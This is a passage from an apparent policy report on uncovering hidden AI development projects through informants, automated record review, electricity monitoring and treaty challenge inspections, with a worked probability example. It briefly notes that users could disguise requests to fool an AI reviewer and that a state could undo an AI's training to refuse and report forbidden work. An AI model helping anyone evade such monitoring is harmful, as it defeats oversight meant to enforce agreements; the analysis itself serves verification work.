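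If automation eventually reduced the number of informed people from 200 to 50, the chance of exposure in the first year would fall from 33 to 10 percent. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as the organization's leaders, the workers who build and maintain data centers, and staff who oversee how the AI is used. A foreign intelligence service would probably find the leaders, who know the program's purpose, the hardest to recruit. It might approach maintenance workers more easily, but they have little idea what the models do. Automation would mainly remove the engineers, who may understand the work and have friends abroad.

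An automated project, however, would leave a written record of much of its research, including code, experiment logs and the instructions people gave the AI systems. Scher proposes that an AI reviewer read this material at declared organizations and report to inspectors only whether it found forbidden work. Other software could screen people's requests to models in monitored data centers. He notes that intensive monitoring raises fewer legal and moral objections when applied to AI systems than when applied to people.

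Inspectors would need access to the computers and a way to tell whether anyone had altered or withheld records. Users might disguise their requests to fool the reviewer. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so the monitoring would have to cover nearly all chips to give much confidence, and it would not cover a secret data center.

Records could also make a single insider more valuable. Alibek had to learn much of the military side of Biopreparat from conversation, but an employee of an automated project might be able to copy a searchable account of the whole project, unless its managers had restricted access.

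Baker and colleagues also mention the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could leave out that training or undo it later, but it would need people to do so, and one of them might reveal it.

### Combining a tip with technical evidence

A tip is most useful if it contains details that investigators can check without the informant's help. Suppose an engineer they know little about claims that a particular warehouse holds a secret military data center. Before hearing his story, they thought this was 5 percent likely. The story raises the probability to 12 percent, as in the earlier example where fabricators were common.

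The investigators then obtain the building's electricity records. If the engineer is telling the truth, there might be an 80 percent chance that the records show the heavy, steady power use of a data center. If he made the story up, the chance might be 5 percent, because few warehouses use that much power. Heavy use would be 16 times as likely if his story is true as if it is false, so finding it would raise the probability that it is true to 68 percent. Ordinary use would lower that probability to about 3 percent. All these inputs are invented, but the example shows how a weak tip and a simple measurement can be fairly convincing together.

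The electricity check could miss a fabricator who named a real data center he had once visited, much as Curveball described real places in Iraq. The records would confirm that the building was full of computers, but not that the army was using them. To test the claim of military use, investigators could ask him who gave the orders, when the chips arrived and which colleagues worked there, and compare his answers with customs records, payments and other people's accounts.

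The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would combine whistleblowers, intelligence work, supply-chain records and power monitoring to find undeclared chips. It would also use challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand such an inspection at any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. At a suspected data center, inspectors could compare the chips and logs with the informant's description and interview the colleagues he had named.

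Technical evidence can also show investigators whom to question. If a declared data center used more power in March than its declared work required, they could interview the people who ran it that month. Tampering with the monitoring would also create witnesses, because someone would have to find a weakness in the chips, interfere with the hardware or change the design at the factory. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a design change, because it needs several layers of approval.

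Without a treaty, the rival could refuse the inspection, and other governments would have to judge the tip from satellite images, trade records and whatever their spies could find.

Acting on a tip can also give the informant away. Pasechnik was already safe in England when inspectors asked to see the institutes he had known. An engineer still working on a hidden AI project would be in danger if inspectors suddenly asked to see one particular warehouse. They could ask for several sites at once to hide which one mattered, or wait for a routine visit, but waiting would give the project more time to finish.
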